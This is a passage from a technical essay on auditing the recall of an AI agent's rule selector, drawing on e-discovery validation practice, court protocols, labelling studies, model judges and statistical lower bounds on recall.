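Many lawyers choose a sample size by habit. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) describe an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For the hypothetical operator, 2% of the excluded pool is 14,800 pairs, eight times the number of applicable pairs the selector found. The margin is narrower when elusion is low, but even a narrow margin can leave recall very uncertain.

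All of Bat-Leah's examples assume that reviewers make no coding errors, so they don't answer Forrest's objection. They are a good argument against control sets, but a weaker one against stratified sampling, which adds only 1,000 documents to the 2,000 in Forrest's elusion sample. If the rejected group is small, or a separate check has shown that reviewers rarely reject responsive documents, an elusion test should be adequate.

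*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) measures recall for the overall effort, whatever combination of software and people did the work, so a responsive document that a reviewer rejected counts as a miss. A defender could also argue that an elusion test is meant to measure only the software, but the requesting party is missing the document either way. Forrest mentions a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the same review scored 100% on an elusion sample and 64% on a blind sample of everything.

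### What the courts ordered

The best-known stratified protocol comes from an antitrust case about broiler chickens. It was signed by Maura Grossman, the court-appointed special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage a case. Under Judge Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), a party that used TAR had to sample 500 documents it had coded as responsive, 500 that reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. The party then mixed the 3,000 documents, and a lawyer who knew the subject labelled each one without being told its group or earlier coding. This lawyer could have worked on the original review, so the labelling was blind but not necessarily independent.

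The producing party gave the other side the recall estimate, a list of the 3,000 documents with their labels, and copies of any responsive, non-privileged ones that the review had missed. Gilbert's order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or repeated what the review had already found. A party that relied entirely on human review still had to sample 500 documents coded responsive and 2,500 rejected ones.

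Lawyers for producing parties object to treating this protocol as a standard. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), in *"Transparency," "Discovery-on-Discovery" Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery*, point out that the parties negotiated heavily over procedures in an unusually large case. They work for Littler, an employment law firm, and argue that federal rules don't require this much disclosure unless someone has first shown a specific deficiency. They could be right about what a court may demand even if elusion samples overstate recall.

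The issue came up again in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*, a group of lawsuits accusing insulin makers and the companies that manage drug benefits of fixing prices. One defendant, Express Scripts, proposed an elusion sample excluding documents that had been through quality control. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, Judge Singh ruled in April 2025 that Express Scripts must follow the *Broiler Chicken* protocol and sample from all the documents subject to TAR. Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol Disputes* quotes the judge's concern that the company's method would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

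Singh decided only that Express Scripts had not justified its own method on the limited record before the court. The ruling did not ban elusion tests, and Singh was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' preferred method on a producing party. The judge also accepted the company's non-binding target of 70% recall. For the time being, Express Scripts did not have to reveal which group each validation document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs can't tell from the documents alone how many misses came from reviewers and how many from the software.

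In the litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, the company wanted to disclose only its recall and prevalence figures. *Pretrial Order No. 9* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) also required it to disclose the numbers behind them. Forrest reports that the court went further in May 2024, rejecting an elusion-only test and requiring samples of 500, 500 and 2,000. This account needs some caution because Forrest advised the plaintiffs' lawyers and the article's footnote gives the docket number of the insulin case.

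Uber faced a similar demand in a separate case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency asked for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked non-responsive, which would show what Uber's reviewers had wrongly rejected. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that Judge Hixson found merit in this request but refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% eleven days before Uber's deadline.

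These decisions show that some judges now want evidence about rejected documents. They don't independently confirm the statistical argument, because much of it comes from Grossman, who signed the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, co-wrote the 2024 comparison and served as Uber's expert in the assault litigation. In the insulin case, Judge Singh also relied on Grossman's views about training the model. But the basic point doesn't depend on expert authority, because a sample of unreviewed documents can't reveal mistakes in the reviewed ones.

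### The rejected group in rule retrieval

Many selectors work in two stages. A fast search finds candidate rules, and a slower model, called a filter or reranker, selects which ones to load. The rules that the slower model rejects correspond to the documents that reviewers read and rejected.

Suppose the hypothetical operator's search proposes 100 rules per situation and a reranker keeps 20. If three quarters of the 200 misses are the reranker's fault, the pairs divide like this:

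| | Pairs | Applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 10,000 | 1,800 |
| Considered and rejected | 40,000 | 150 |
| Never considered | 700,000 | 50 |

An audit that samples only the rules the reranker never considered will tend to estimate recall at 1,800 / 1,850, or 97%, when the true figure is 90%. The error is even worse for a selector that checks the condition of every rule. The audit would then have nothing to sample, so it would put recall at 100% however many applicable rules the model had rejected.

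Treating everything retrieved as applicable is a much bigger mistake here than in document review. Lawyers count a document as found only after someone has coded it as responsive, but most selectors load extra rules on purpose. Only 18% of the hypothetical operator's 10,000 retrieved pairs are applicable. If the operator counted all 10,000 as applicable, even a perfect count of the 200 misses would give a recall of 98% instead of the correct 90%. The operator can avoid this by labelling 500 retrieved pairs, which is enough to estimate the 18% to within about 3.4 percentage points.

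To sample the groups separately, the operator has to log which rules each stage considered and dropped. Without a log, the operator can still sample all 740,000 excluded pairs as one group. That gives a valid estimate of the misses but doesn't show which stage caused them, and most of the labels go to rules that were never close to being chosen.

The sample sizes from *Broiler Chicken* would be far too small for this operator. A sample of 500 rejected pairs would contain about two applicable ones on average, and a sample of 2,000 never-considered pairs would usually contain none. A single applicable pair among the 2,000 would represent 350 missed pairs and could lower the recall estimate from about 92% to 78%.

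The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) recommends larger samples for checking a keyword search that narrows a collection before review, much as the selector's first stage does. The default is 400 documents from those the search kept and 6,000 from those it excluded. Even a sample of 6,000 never-considered pairs would contain no applicable rule about two times in three. The protocol acknowledges that when responsive documents are extremely rare, there may be no sample size that is both affordable and informative.

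## Deciding which rules should have applied

A recall figure depends on someone's judgement of which rules applied, and careful people can disagree substantially about that. In a document review that the law firm Redgrave studied in 2026, recall was 64% by an expert's judgement and about 97% by the reviewers' own. An operator therefore needs a written labelling standard before the sampling formulas are much use.

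### The labelling question

For each pair of rule and situation, the labeller should decide whether the rule's condition holds, using only the information available when the selector ran. Asking whether the rule is "relevant" leads to looser answers, because a rule about freezing cards is relevant to almost any conversation about cards.

The time limit matters because a labeller who reads a whole conversation knows how it ended. Suppose the agent discovers a fraud alert three messages after the selector ran. The labeller may decide that the rule on accounts with a recent alert applied all along, even though nobody could tell at selection time. Labellers should see only the context as it stood when the selector ran, and they need a third answer, "can't tell yet". An operator should count the "can't tell yet" pairs as applicable if they want the agent to go and check for alerts, or leave them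 out if they want to test the selector only on information it had. Either choice is defensible if the operator makes it before seeing the results.

Vague conditions cause disagreement even among experts. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NormasTCU*, had four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judge which of the court's own rules and orders were relevant to 46 search queries. The auditors had helped curate these documents, yet on 18% of the query-document pairs at least one called the document relevant and another irrelevant. One query was "rules of procedure". The court and its training institute each have their own, and later orders amend both. An auditor could reasonably accept all of these or only the court's main text.

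Labellers can also reject nearly everything when a condition is vague, as they did with the ambiguous topic in the Irish lawsuit, for which measured recall was almost perfect. Written examples of what does and doesn't meet the condition narrow the range of interpretations. If some pairs remain doubtful, the operator can calculate recall twice, once counting them as applicable and once not.

Labellers also need a convention for overridden rules. The uninsured airline passenger who booked an hour ago meets the conditions of both the insurance rule and the 24-hour exception, so both are applicable. If the selector retrieves only the insurance rule, recall is 50%, but the agent has only the wrong instruction. Labellers should mark the insurance rule as overridden so that the operator can also calculate recall over just the rules that decide the case, which is zero in this example.

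Duplicates distort recall in the other direction. If two documents contain the same duty and the selector retrieves only one, counting pairs adds a harmless miss. Suppose 60 of the hypothetical operator's 200 misses are copies of a rule that the selector did retrieve in the same situation. Without them, recall rises from 90% to 92.8%. The operator should group copies before the audit and count a group as retrieved if any member was. This is safe only when the copies are interchangeable, so rules that differ in a deadline or an exception should stay separate.

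### Why labelling only retrieved rules inflates recall

The most dependable procedure is to draw situations at random and label whether each rule applies to each one, but this is slow. At ten seconds per rule, a person would need about four hours to label 1,500 rules for a single situation. Marcovitz could label every pair of situation and policy because the airline had only 36 policies and a model did the labeling.

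Search researchers usually save effort by pooling, which means labelling only the items that at least one system retrieved and treating the rest as irrelevant. Fernandes and colleagues' collection contains about 666,000 combinations of query and document, and people judged 812 of them. The candidates came from three search pipelines that differed only in the text fields they indexed, and the researchers added some by hand. The auditors could also suggest documents missing from the pool, and they suggested seven. Fernandes and colleagues take this as a sign that the pool had caught most of the relevant documents. It is weak evidence, because the auditors had to think of missing documents unprompted. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study wrongly believed that they had found most of the relevant documents.

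A rule that no system retrieved can't count as a miss, so if the labels are right, any error in pooled recall is an overestimate. If the hypothetical operator labels only what its own selector retrieved, measured recall is 100% by construction. Adding a second selector helps to the extent that it finds rules the first one missed. If it also finds 90% of the applicable pairs and its misses are unrelated to the first selector's, it will find about 180 of the 200 missed pairs, and the pooled estimate will be 90.9%, close to the true 90%. If it uses similar embeddings and finds only 40 of the 200, the estimate will be 97.8%. The second case is more realistic when both selectors rely on similar wording.

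### The Redgrave study

Redgrave's study, published in June 2026, compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In the first, 24 people used an active learning tool from the software company Relativity. The tool ranks documents and learns from the reviewers' decisions. The second used aiR, Relativity's generative AI tool, which labels documents according to written instructions.

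The test was deliberately difficult. Keeling's *Results Are In* explains that a document was responsive only if it contained evidence of complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding federal requirements; mentioning opioids or sales wasn't enough. Cimplifi supplied the reviewers, who did not know they were part of a study, according to its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

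An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's scores or reasoning and found 73 responsive. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Reviewers with active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive in the sample | 120 | 224 |
| Expert agreed | 47 | 64 |
| Recall | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) |
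| Precision | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) |
| Human time | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

The active learning review had already scored 100% on its own elusion test. Redgrave's explanation, quoted by ACEDS, is that reviewers had read responsive documents and wrongly rejected them. If he is right, the team missed over a third of the responsive documents, and the AI would have caught most of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in recall, since the two intervals don't overlap.

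Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data in October and concluded that the two figures aren't comparable, because the reviewers' decisions filtered the active learning tool's results but not aiR's. With that filter applied to both, active learning has a recall of 64% and aiR 59.5%. Without it, active learning has a recall of 97.2% and aiR 88%.

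The unfiltered comparison overstates how well active learning did, because it sent reviewers 34,409 documents, 76% of the collection, while aiR flagged about 22%. Cormack and Grossman accept that the cost of review would probably make unfiltered active learning disproportionate. Their better evidence is their own older machine-learning method, which roughly matched aiR after training on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions.

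The reviewers and the expert often disagreed on the labels. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers accepted. In the sample, both accepted 48 documents, only the expert accepted 25, and only the reviewers accepted 76. Overlap, the number both accepted divided by the number at least one accepted, is 48 / 149, or 0.322. This is within the range of 0.158 to 0.350 that Cormack and Grossman list for earlier comparisons between professional reviewers. Even one expert who judged the same documents twice had overlaps of only 0.602 to 0.806.

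The reviewers later coded the documents that the tool had set aside. Based on that coding, reading everything would have found 48 of the 73 documents the expert considered responsive (66%), just one more than the active learning review found. By the reviewers' own standard, the active learning review found 120 of 124 responsive documents, or about 97%. Nearly all of the apparent failure therefore comes from the expert and the reviewers disagreeing about which documents were responsive.

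It is harder to say whether that difference was error. The expert presumably understood the legal test better than contract reviewers did, which supports Redgrave. But after the blind review, Redgrave showed the expert aiR's reasoning for 151 documents that aiR had flagged and the expert had rejected, and the expert changed ten to responsive. Keeling presents these changes as the AI finding documents that a person had missed. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, replies that nobody can tell whether the reasoning corrected the expert or merely persuaded them, because no second expert checked the changes and nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning could also persuade the expert to drop a "responsive" label.

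The second look also has the same flaw as pooling. It covered only documents that aiR had flagged, so every change had to favour aiR. With the ten added, aiR's recall would be 74 of 83, or 89%, while the reviewers' could be from 57% to 69%.

Both sides have something at stake. Keeling's account appeared on Relativity's blog, and Cormack and Grossman developed the methods they recommend over aiR. One expert's labels can't settle the dispute, but they show an operator what to measure. If a second careful person labels the same situations, the operator can calculate that person's recall against the reference labels. A selector with 64% recall nearly matches a second person who scores 66%, but falls far short of one who scores 95%.

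### Blind labelling

In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) use a similar benchmark. They argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels are independent of the process under test, and that it is most useful for comparing methods. In the Irish insurance case, they tried two ways of mixing blind judgements into a review to compare its recall with what reading every document would have achieved. An operator's labels are blind if the labeller doesn't know whether the selector retrieved the rule.

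Hiding that fact isn't enough, because the surrounding items also affect judgements. *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people judged the same documents mixed into different sets. They judged these documents relevant 54% of the time when the rest of the set was chosen at random or because the model was unsure about it, and 42% of the time when the rest was chosen as likely to be relevant.

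Labellers also drift over time. On one topic in the Irish review, Harbison and colleagues found a barrister who was still marking 97% of a batch as relevant when two colleagues at the same stage were down to 15% and 3%, even though the written criterion was available throughout. Pairs of barristers with the same briefing agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both labelled, depending on the topic. The solicitors who checked their work agreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers agreed with each other, so a senior checker may just add another opinion.

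Labellers may miss applicable rules more often when those rules are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated baggage screening in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. In the hypothetical operator's excluded pool, only one pair in 3,700 is applicable. Reading rules isn't visual search, though, and Roegiest and Cormack's result suggests the opposite effect, since people accepted more documents when the surrounding set was not chosen for relevance.

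An operator can guard against both effects by shuffling retrieved and excluded pairs into one stream. Any shift in a labeller's standard then affects both groups instead of only the misses. Having two people independently label some of the pairs reveals drift and may also catch more applicable rules. In the breast screening study, inserting test cases to keep screeners alert led to no more detected cancers than having two people read each scan.

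### Model judges

A model can label all 750,000 pairs, which no team of people will do. Current evidence suggests that model judges label too many pairs relevant. Fernandes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and a Brazilian model judge the same 812 pairs that the auditors had judged. All three models labeled fewer documents irrelevant than any auditor did. Of the 360 pairs that every auditor labeled irrelevant, the models labeled between 23% and 52% at least partly relevant. These pairs were hard to judge because most had come from a search engine's top results, and stronger models now exist.

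The model labels ranked 15 search systems in much the same order as the human labels did on measures that reward putting the best documents first. The model labels were less reliable for precision and recall in the top ten, and Fernandes and colleagues advise against using them for either. Agreement on rankings also weakens among good systems, which matters to an operator choosing between two good selectors. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings with a maximum of 1, dropped to about 0.51 for the 20 best systems.

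Discarding the judge's less confident answers may not help. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on web search passages and found that they were almost as confident when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they were right. Superficial features also affected the scores; shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered its score. The best current models are far stronger, so the size of their errors may differ.

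Using the same model as selector and judge is a more basic danger. If the model wrongly rejects a rule during selection, it will usually reject it again when given the same question as judge, and the audit won't record the miss. Judging with a different model and a different prompt reduces this problem, but both models can still misread the same vague condition.

Common agreement scores are a poor way to choose a judge for this task. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-as-a-Judge* that some of these scores understate agreement when most labels are the same, and they recommend a statistic called Gwet's AC2 instead. It may suit their task, which is rating legal search results from 1 to 4, but a judge that always answered "not applicable" would score above 0.99 on it for the hypothetical operator's pairs. The operator needs to measure separately how often the judge flags inapplicable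 pairs and how often it misses applicable ones.

### How a small error rate swamps the misses

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of inapplicable pairs. The hypothetical operator's excluded pool contains 739,800 of those, so the judge produces about 740 false misses. If it also finds all 200 real misses, the total is 940, and measured recall is 1,800 / 2,740, or 66%, when true recall is 90%. To keep the false misses down to 20, the judge could wrongly flag only about one inapplicable pair in 37,000.

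Overlooking applicable pairs makes recall look higher than it is. If true recall were 90%, a judge with no false alarms that found only half of the real misses would produce an estimate of about 95%. False alarms lower the estimate, so the two errors can partly cancel, and a plausible recall figure doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

The textbook correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of applicable pairs it flags) and its specificity (the share of inapplicable pairs it leaves alone). The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, and

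true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag 180 of the 200 real misses and raise 740 false alarms, which together make up 0.1243% of the excluded pool. The formula corrects this rate to 0.027%, which is equivalent to the 200 real misses.

In practice the operator has to estimate the false-alarm rate from human labels, and a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. If the estimate is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives 35 misses and a recall of 98%. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 human labels, over half of the excluded pool. The formula is correct, but it is nearly useless when false alarms outnumber real misses.

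### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A better approach uses the judge to decide where people should look. The operator draws a random sample of pairs for a person to label, and may sample some groups more heavily as long as every pair has a known chance, p, of selection. Pairs that the person doesn't label keep the model's label, 1 for applicable and 0 for not. The others get

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / p

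The sum of the corrected labels estimates how many pairs the person would have called applicable if they had labelled every pair. Dividing by p makes each labelled pair also represent similar pairs that nobody labelled. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the method relies on the random draw and not on the judge's error rates. Statisticians call this design-based estimation. Prediction-powered inference, in its simplest form, is the same calculation with an equal p for every pair.

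In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used this approach to check software that removes racial information from police reports before prosecutors read them. GPT-4.1 redacted the reports, and GPT-5.5, using different prompts, looked for anything it had missed. The researchers also added a small random sample of human labels in case both models missed the same things. They estimated that 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained something that California law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. The checking model was often too strict, sometimes flagging a person's height or the name of a county.

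For the hypothetical operator, a person can label all 920 flagged pairs, so p is 1 and the human labels replace the judge's. This removes the 740 false misses and confirms the 180 real ones. The other 20 misses are among the 739,080 pairs the judge left unflagged, and the person also labels a random 2,000 of those.

Allocating the 2,920 labels this way reduces the typical sampling error in the estimated number of misses to about 86, from about 225 with a plain random sample of the excluded pool. The plain random sample would contain fewer than one applicable pair on average.

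About 95% of the time, the sample of 2,000 unflagged pairs will contain no applicable pair, and the recall estimate will be 1,800 / 1,980, or 91%. Otherwise it will usually contain one, which stands for 370 pairs and lowers the estimate to 77%. These errors average out over many audits, but the operator runs only one. Even when the sample contains no applicable pair, the judge may have missed some outside it, so any guaranteed bound has to allow for misses among the unflagged pairs.

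The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. If Redgrave had corrected a model judge, the active learning review's estimated recall would have been near 64% with the expert's labels and near 97% with the reviewers' labels. An operator with two labellers can run the calculation with each person's labels and publish both results.

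## Turning a sample into a guaranteed lower bound

A recall estimate can be far from the truth when the sample happens to contain few or no missed items. An auditor who has to show that recall meets some minimum needs a lower bound that allows for an unlucky sample.

### What a point estimate hides

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives the example of a search that found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 among 100,000 unretrieved ones, for a true recall of 25%. An auditor labels 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents. On average, the unretrieved sample contains three relevant documents, which gives the correct recall estimate. But in about one audit in five, the sample contains either one, which gives an estimate of about 50%, or none, which gives 100%. Over many audits the estimates average 31%, because drawing too few missed documents raises the estimate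 more than drawing too many lowers it.

A smaller sample makes this worse. If the auditor labelled only 20 unretrieved documents, more than half of audits would find no misses and report perfect recall for a search that found a quarter of the documents. Webber points out that people who check their own searches this way have a reason to label fewer documents.

The usual remedy is to report an interval around the estimate. The standard method, the normal approximation, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval. This works when estimates vary symmetrically from sample to sample, but recall estimates don't, and they can't exceed 100%. The method also calculates the standard error from the sample. If a share p of n sampled documents is relevant, the estimated variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, which is zero when p is zero. So if an auditor labels every retrieved document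 and finds no relevant documents in a sample of the unretrieved ones, the method gives a recall of 100% with an interval of zero width.

Webber simulated searches with the large collections and few relevant documents typical of e-discovery. The normal method's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. It also gave strange results on real data from the 2009 legal track of TREC, a series of search experiments organised by the US standards agency NIST. For one team with an estimated recall of 78%, the interval ran from 49% to 107%, although the team had missed several documents known to be relevant. For another team, with an estimate of 87%, the interval ran from 83% to 90%, while a better method put the lower end at 62%.

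That better method uses the sample to calculate the probability of each possible number of relevant documents, both among the documents the search retrieved and among those it did not. It then draws 40,000 pairs of numbers from those probabilities, computes recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the e-discovery simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. They averaged 28 percentage points wide, compared with 23 for the normal method.

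The 95% is an average over many simulated searches, so the method can do worse on a particular collection. The method also gives two-sided intervals, while an operator mostly cares about the lower end. Webber left one-sided limits to later work and noted that anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum needs an exact method.

### Margins of error

Lawyers often describe a validation sample by its margin of error, such as "plus or minus 5% at 95% confidence". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, an article by Grossman and Cormack, objects that this is a roundabout way of saying that someone drew 385 documents. "Plus or minus 2%" likewise means about 2,400. Both numbers come from a formula that ignores the collection and the search. To estimate a share to within a margin d, in the worst case where the share is one half, the auditor needs

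n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

documents, which is 385 for d = 0.05 and 2,401 for d = 0.02.

The margin applies to the share of all sampled documents that are responsive. Recall is the share of responsive documents that the search found, and the sample may contain very few responsive documents. If 1% of a collection is responsive, a random sample of 2,400 contains about 24 responsive documents. If the search found 18 of them, the recall estimate is 75%, but an exact 95% interval runs from 53% to 90%, much wider than plus or minus 2%. The ACEDS guide to sample sizes gives the same warning.

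*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* concludes that samples of this size can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. It also argues that nobody can estimate recall precisely for a single search. That is a fair objection to a claim of "75% recall, plus or minus 2%", but a weaker one to a lower limit, which can be loose and still useful as long as it is rarely false.

### Why labels on retrieved items are not enough

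Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide the one-sided, guaranteed limits that Webber left open. They first prove that an auditor can't get such a limit from the retrieved items alone.

Suppose two collections have the same documents, the same selector and the same labels on retrieved items, but every excluded item in the second collection is relevant. An auditor who labels only retrieved items sees the same evidence in both, so any procedure gives the same upper limit on misses. For that limit to be correct at least 95% of the time in the second collection, it must cover the whole excluded pool at least 95% of the time. It must therefore cover the whole pool equally often in the first collection, however few relevant items the selector missed there.

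Labelling more retrieved pairs doesn't help, and neither does any amount of unlabelled data. If the hypothetical operator labelled all 10,000 retrieved pairs, it would know its precision exactly, but its recall could still be anything from 0.24% to 100%.

An auditor could reasonably assume that not all of the excluded pool is relevant. A model of how relevance falls off down a ranking can turn that assumption into a numerical limit, but the limit is only as reliable as the model.

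### The limit when the sample contains no misses

Suppose a share p of the excluded pool is relevant and the auditor labels n items drawn at random from it. The chance that none of them is relevant is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a large p this chance is tiny, so a sample without misses is evidence that p is small. The auditor picks a tolerated error rate α, 5% for a 95% certificate, and reports the largest p for which the chance is still at least α:

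(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If the true share is above this limit, the chance of a sample without misses was below α, so the auditor will wrongly report this limit in fewer than 5% of audits. Solving for n gives the number of labels needed to certify that at most a share ε of the pool is relevant:

n ≥ log(α) / log(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/ε, which statisticians call the rule of three.

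If the sample contains k relevant items, the auditor reports the largest p for which the chance of finding k or fewer is at least α. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is called "exact" because it uses true binomial probabilities rather than an approximation, but it is cautious, with a real confidence usually somewhat above the stated level. The table gives the number of labels needed at 95% confidence.

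| Largest share of the excluded pool that may be relevant | Labels needed if none is relevant | Labels needed if one is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The smallest samples require the least labeling, but they often fail to certify a system that meets the limit. If an operator plans for 299 labels to certify a limit of 1% and the true share is 0.5%, the sample will contain no misses, and so certify the limit, only 22% of the time. Even if the true share is 0.1%, one audit in four will find a miss and fail. With 473 labels, the audit can find one miss and still certify the limit, and it succeeds 92% of the time when the true share is 0.1%. An operator who expects a few misses should therefore plan for more than the minimum.

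### Sampling from a finite pool

The binomial calculation treats each draw as independent, as if the auditor put every item back before drawing the next. Real auditors don't label the same item twice, so each irrelevant item they draw leaves a slightly higher share of relevant ones behind. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If the pool has N₀ items, of which m are relevant, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

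C(N₀ − m, n) / C(N₀, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The auditor reports the largest whole number m for which this chance is at least α.

Suppose a sample of 50 items from a pool of 100 contains no relevant items. If the pool had four relevant items, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 5.9%. With five, the chance is 2.8%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore four relevant items in the pool. The binomial formula gives a limit of 5.8% of the pool, which allows five. When the sample is a small part of the pool, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

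The hypergeometric limit covers only the pool the auditor sampled. An operator who wants to extend the result to future traffic has to use the binomial version.

### How many labels any audit needs

Factories have long used a method much like zero-miss sampling to accept or reject shipments. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's more original result is a proof that no audit can do much better.

Suppose the excluded pool has N₀ items, none of them relevant, and the auditor labels T of them and certifies that there are fewer than m misses. Now suppose instead that m randomly chosen items in the pool had been relevant. The chance that the auditor would have labelled at least one of them is at most T × m / N₀. If the auditor had labelled none of them, it would have seen the same labels and issued the same certificate, which would have been false.

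A valid audit may issue a false certificate with probability at most δ. A useful one should also certify a clean pool with probability at least 1 − β. Together these requirements give

1 − β − (T × m / N₀) ≤ δ, so T ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m

where T is now the average number of excluded items labelled when the pool is clean. The simple zero-miss sample needs at most (N₀ / m) × log(1/δ) labels, plus one for rounding. Both quantities grow in proportion to N₀ / m, so the simple audit is within a constant factor of the best possible one.

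An auditor using the simple method needs 299 labels to rule out 700 or more misses among 70,000 excluded items. When δ and β are both 5%, any valid method needs at least 90 labels on average. A better method could therefore reduce the number of labels by at most about 70%, and the proof doesn't show that any method achieves that reduction.

The result holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier labels and also labels every retrieved item. It also holds if the auditor uses a model to pick out suspicious items, because the certificate has to be valid wherever the misses are. A model judge can make a recall estimate more precise, but it can't greatly reduce the number of labels needed for this kind of guarantee unless the auditor assumes something about what the judge fails to detect.

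The bound therefore requires many labels when the number of tolerable misses is small compared with the pool. To rule out 200 or more misses among 740,000 excluded pairs, the hypothetical operator would have to label about 11,000 pairs and find none applicable.

### From few misses to high recall

A limit on misses says little about recall until the auditor knows how many relevant items there are. If the missed items are at most a share u of the whole collection, and relevant items are at least a share a, then

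recall ≥ 1 − u / a

If a certificate shows that misses are at most 0.5% of the collection, recall is guaranteed to be at least 95% at 10% prevalence and at least 50% at 1% prevalence, but there is no guarantee at 0.5% prevalence.

The auditor can get the missing number by reviewing everything the selector retrieved, as people usually do in document review anyway. Where that would cost too much, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari sample both the retrieved and excluded pools. If the retrieved pool contains M₁ relevant items and the excluded pool contains M₀, recall is M₁ / (M₁ + M₀), which rises with M₁ and falls with M₀. The auditor computes a lower limit L for M₁ from the retrieved sample and an upper limit U for M₀ from the excluded sample. If both limits hold, recall is at least L / (L + U). If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance that either fails is at most 5%, so the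 recall limit holds with 95% confidence.

In their worked example, a selector flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and excludes the other 70,000. The auditor labels 300 excluded sentences and finds none relevant. At the 2.5% error rate, the binomial upper limit on the relevant share of the excluded pool is 1.22%, or about 855 sentences, and the hypergeometric upper limit is 853 sentences. The auditor also labels 500 flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant, which gives an estimate of about 6,000 relevant sentences among the 30,000 and a lower limit of 4,983. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%.

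The point estimate from the same labels is 100%. This table shows how the results change if the excluded sample contains one or two relevant sentences:

| Relevant sentences among the 300 excluded | Estimated misses | Upper limit on misses | Estimated recall | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 853 | 100% | 85.3% |
| 1 | 233 | 1,287 | 96.3% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 467 | 1,668 | 92.8% | 74.9% |

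Each additional miss in the sample lowers guaranteed recall by about five percentage points. An operator who had promised to miss fewer than 1,000 sentences, or 1% of the collection, could keep that promise only if the sample contained no misses.

The example divides its 800 labels poorly for measuring recall. Webber found that giving about four fifths of the labels to the unretrieved pool kept intervals close to their narrowest over a range of searches. With 640 excluded sentences and 160 flagged ones, and the same rate of relevance in each sample as before, the guaranteed recall would rise from 85% to about 91%. Dividing the error rate unequally would also help. With the original samples, allowing 4% for the excluded pool and 1% for the flagged one would add about one percentage point, provided that the auditor chose this division before seeing any labels.

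A plain random sample of the whole collection would do better still in this case. The auditor keeps only the relevant items and counts how many the selector missed, which bounds recall directly. If 6% of the sentences are relevant, 800 labels should produce about 48 relevant ones. If the selector flagged all 48, recall would be at least 94% at 95% confidence. The sample has to be drawn without regard to the selector, because relevant items found by reviewing flagged sentences can't include any that the selector missed. This approach suits a collection where 6% of items are relevant, but the same 800 labels would give the hypothetical operator only about two applicable pairs.

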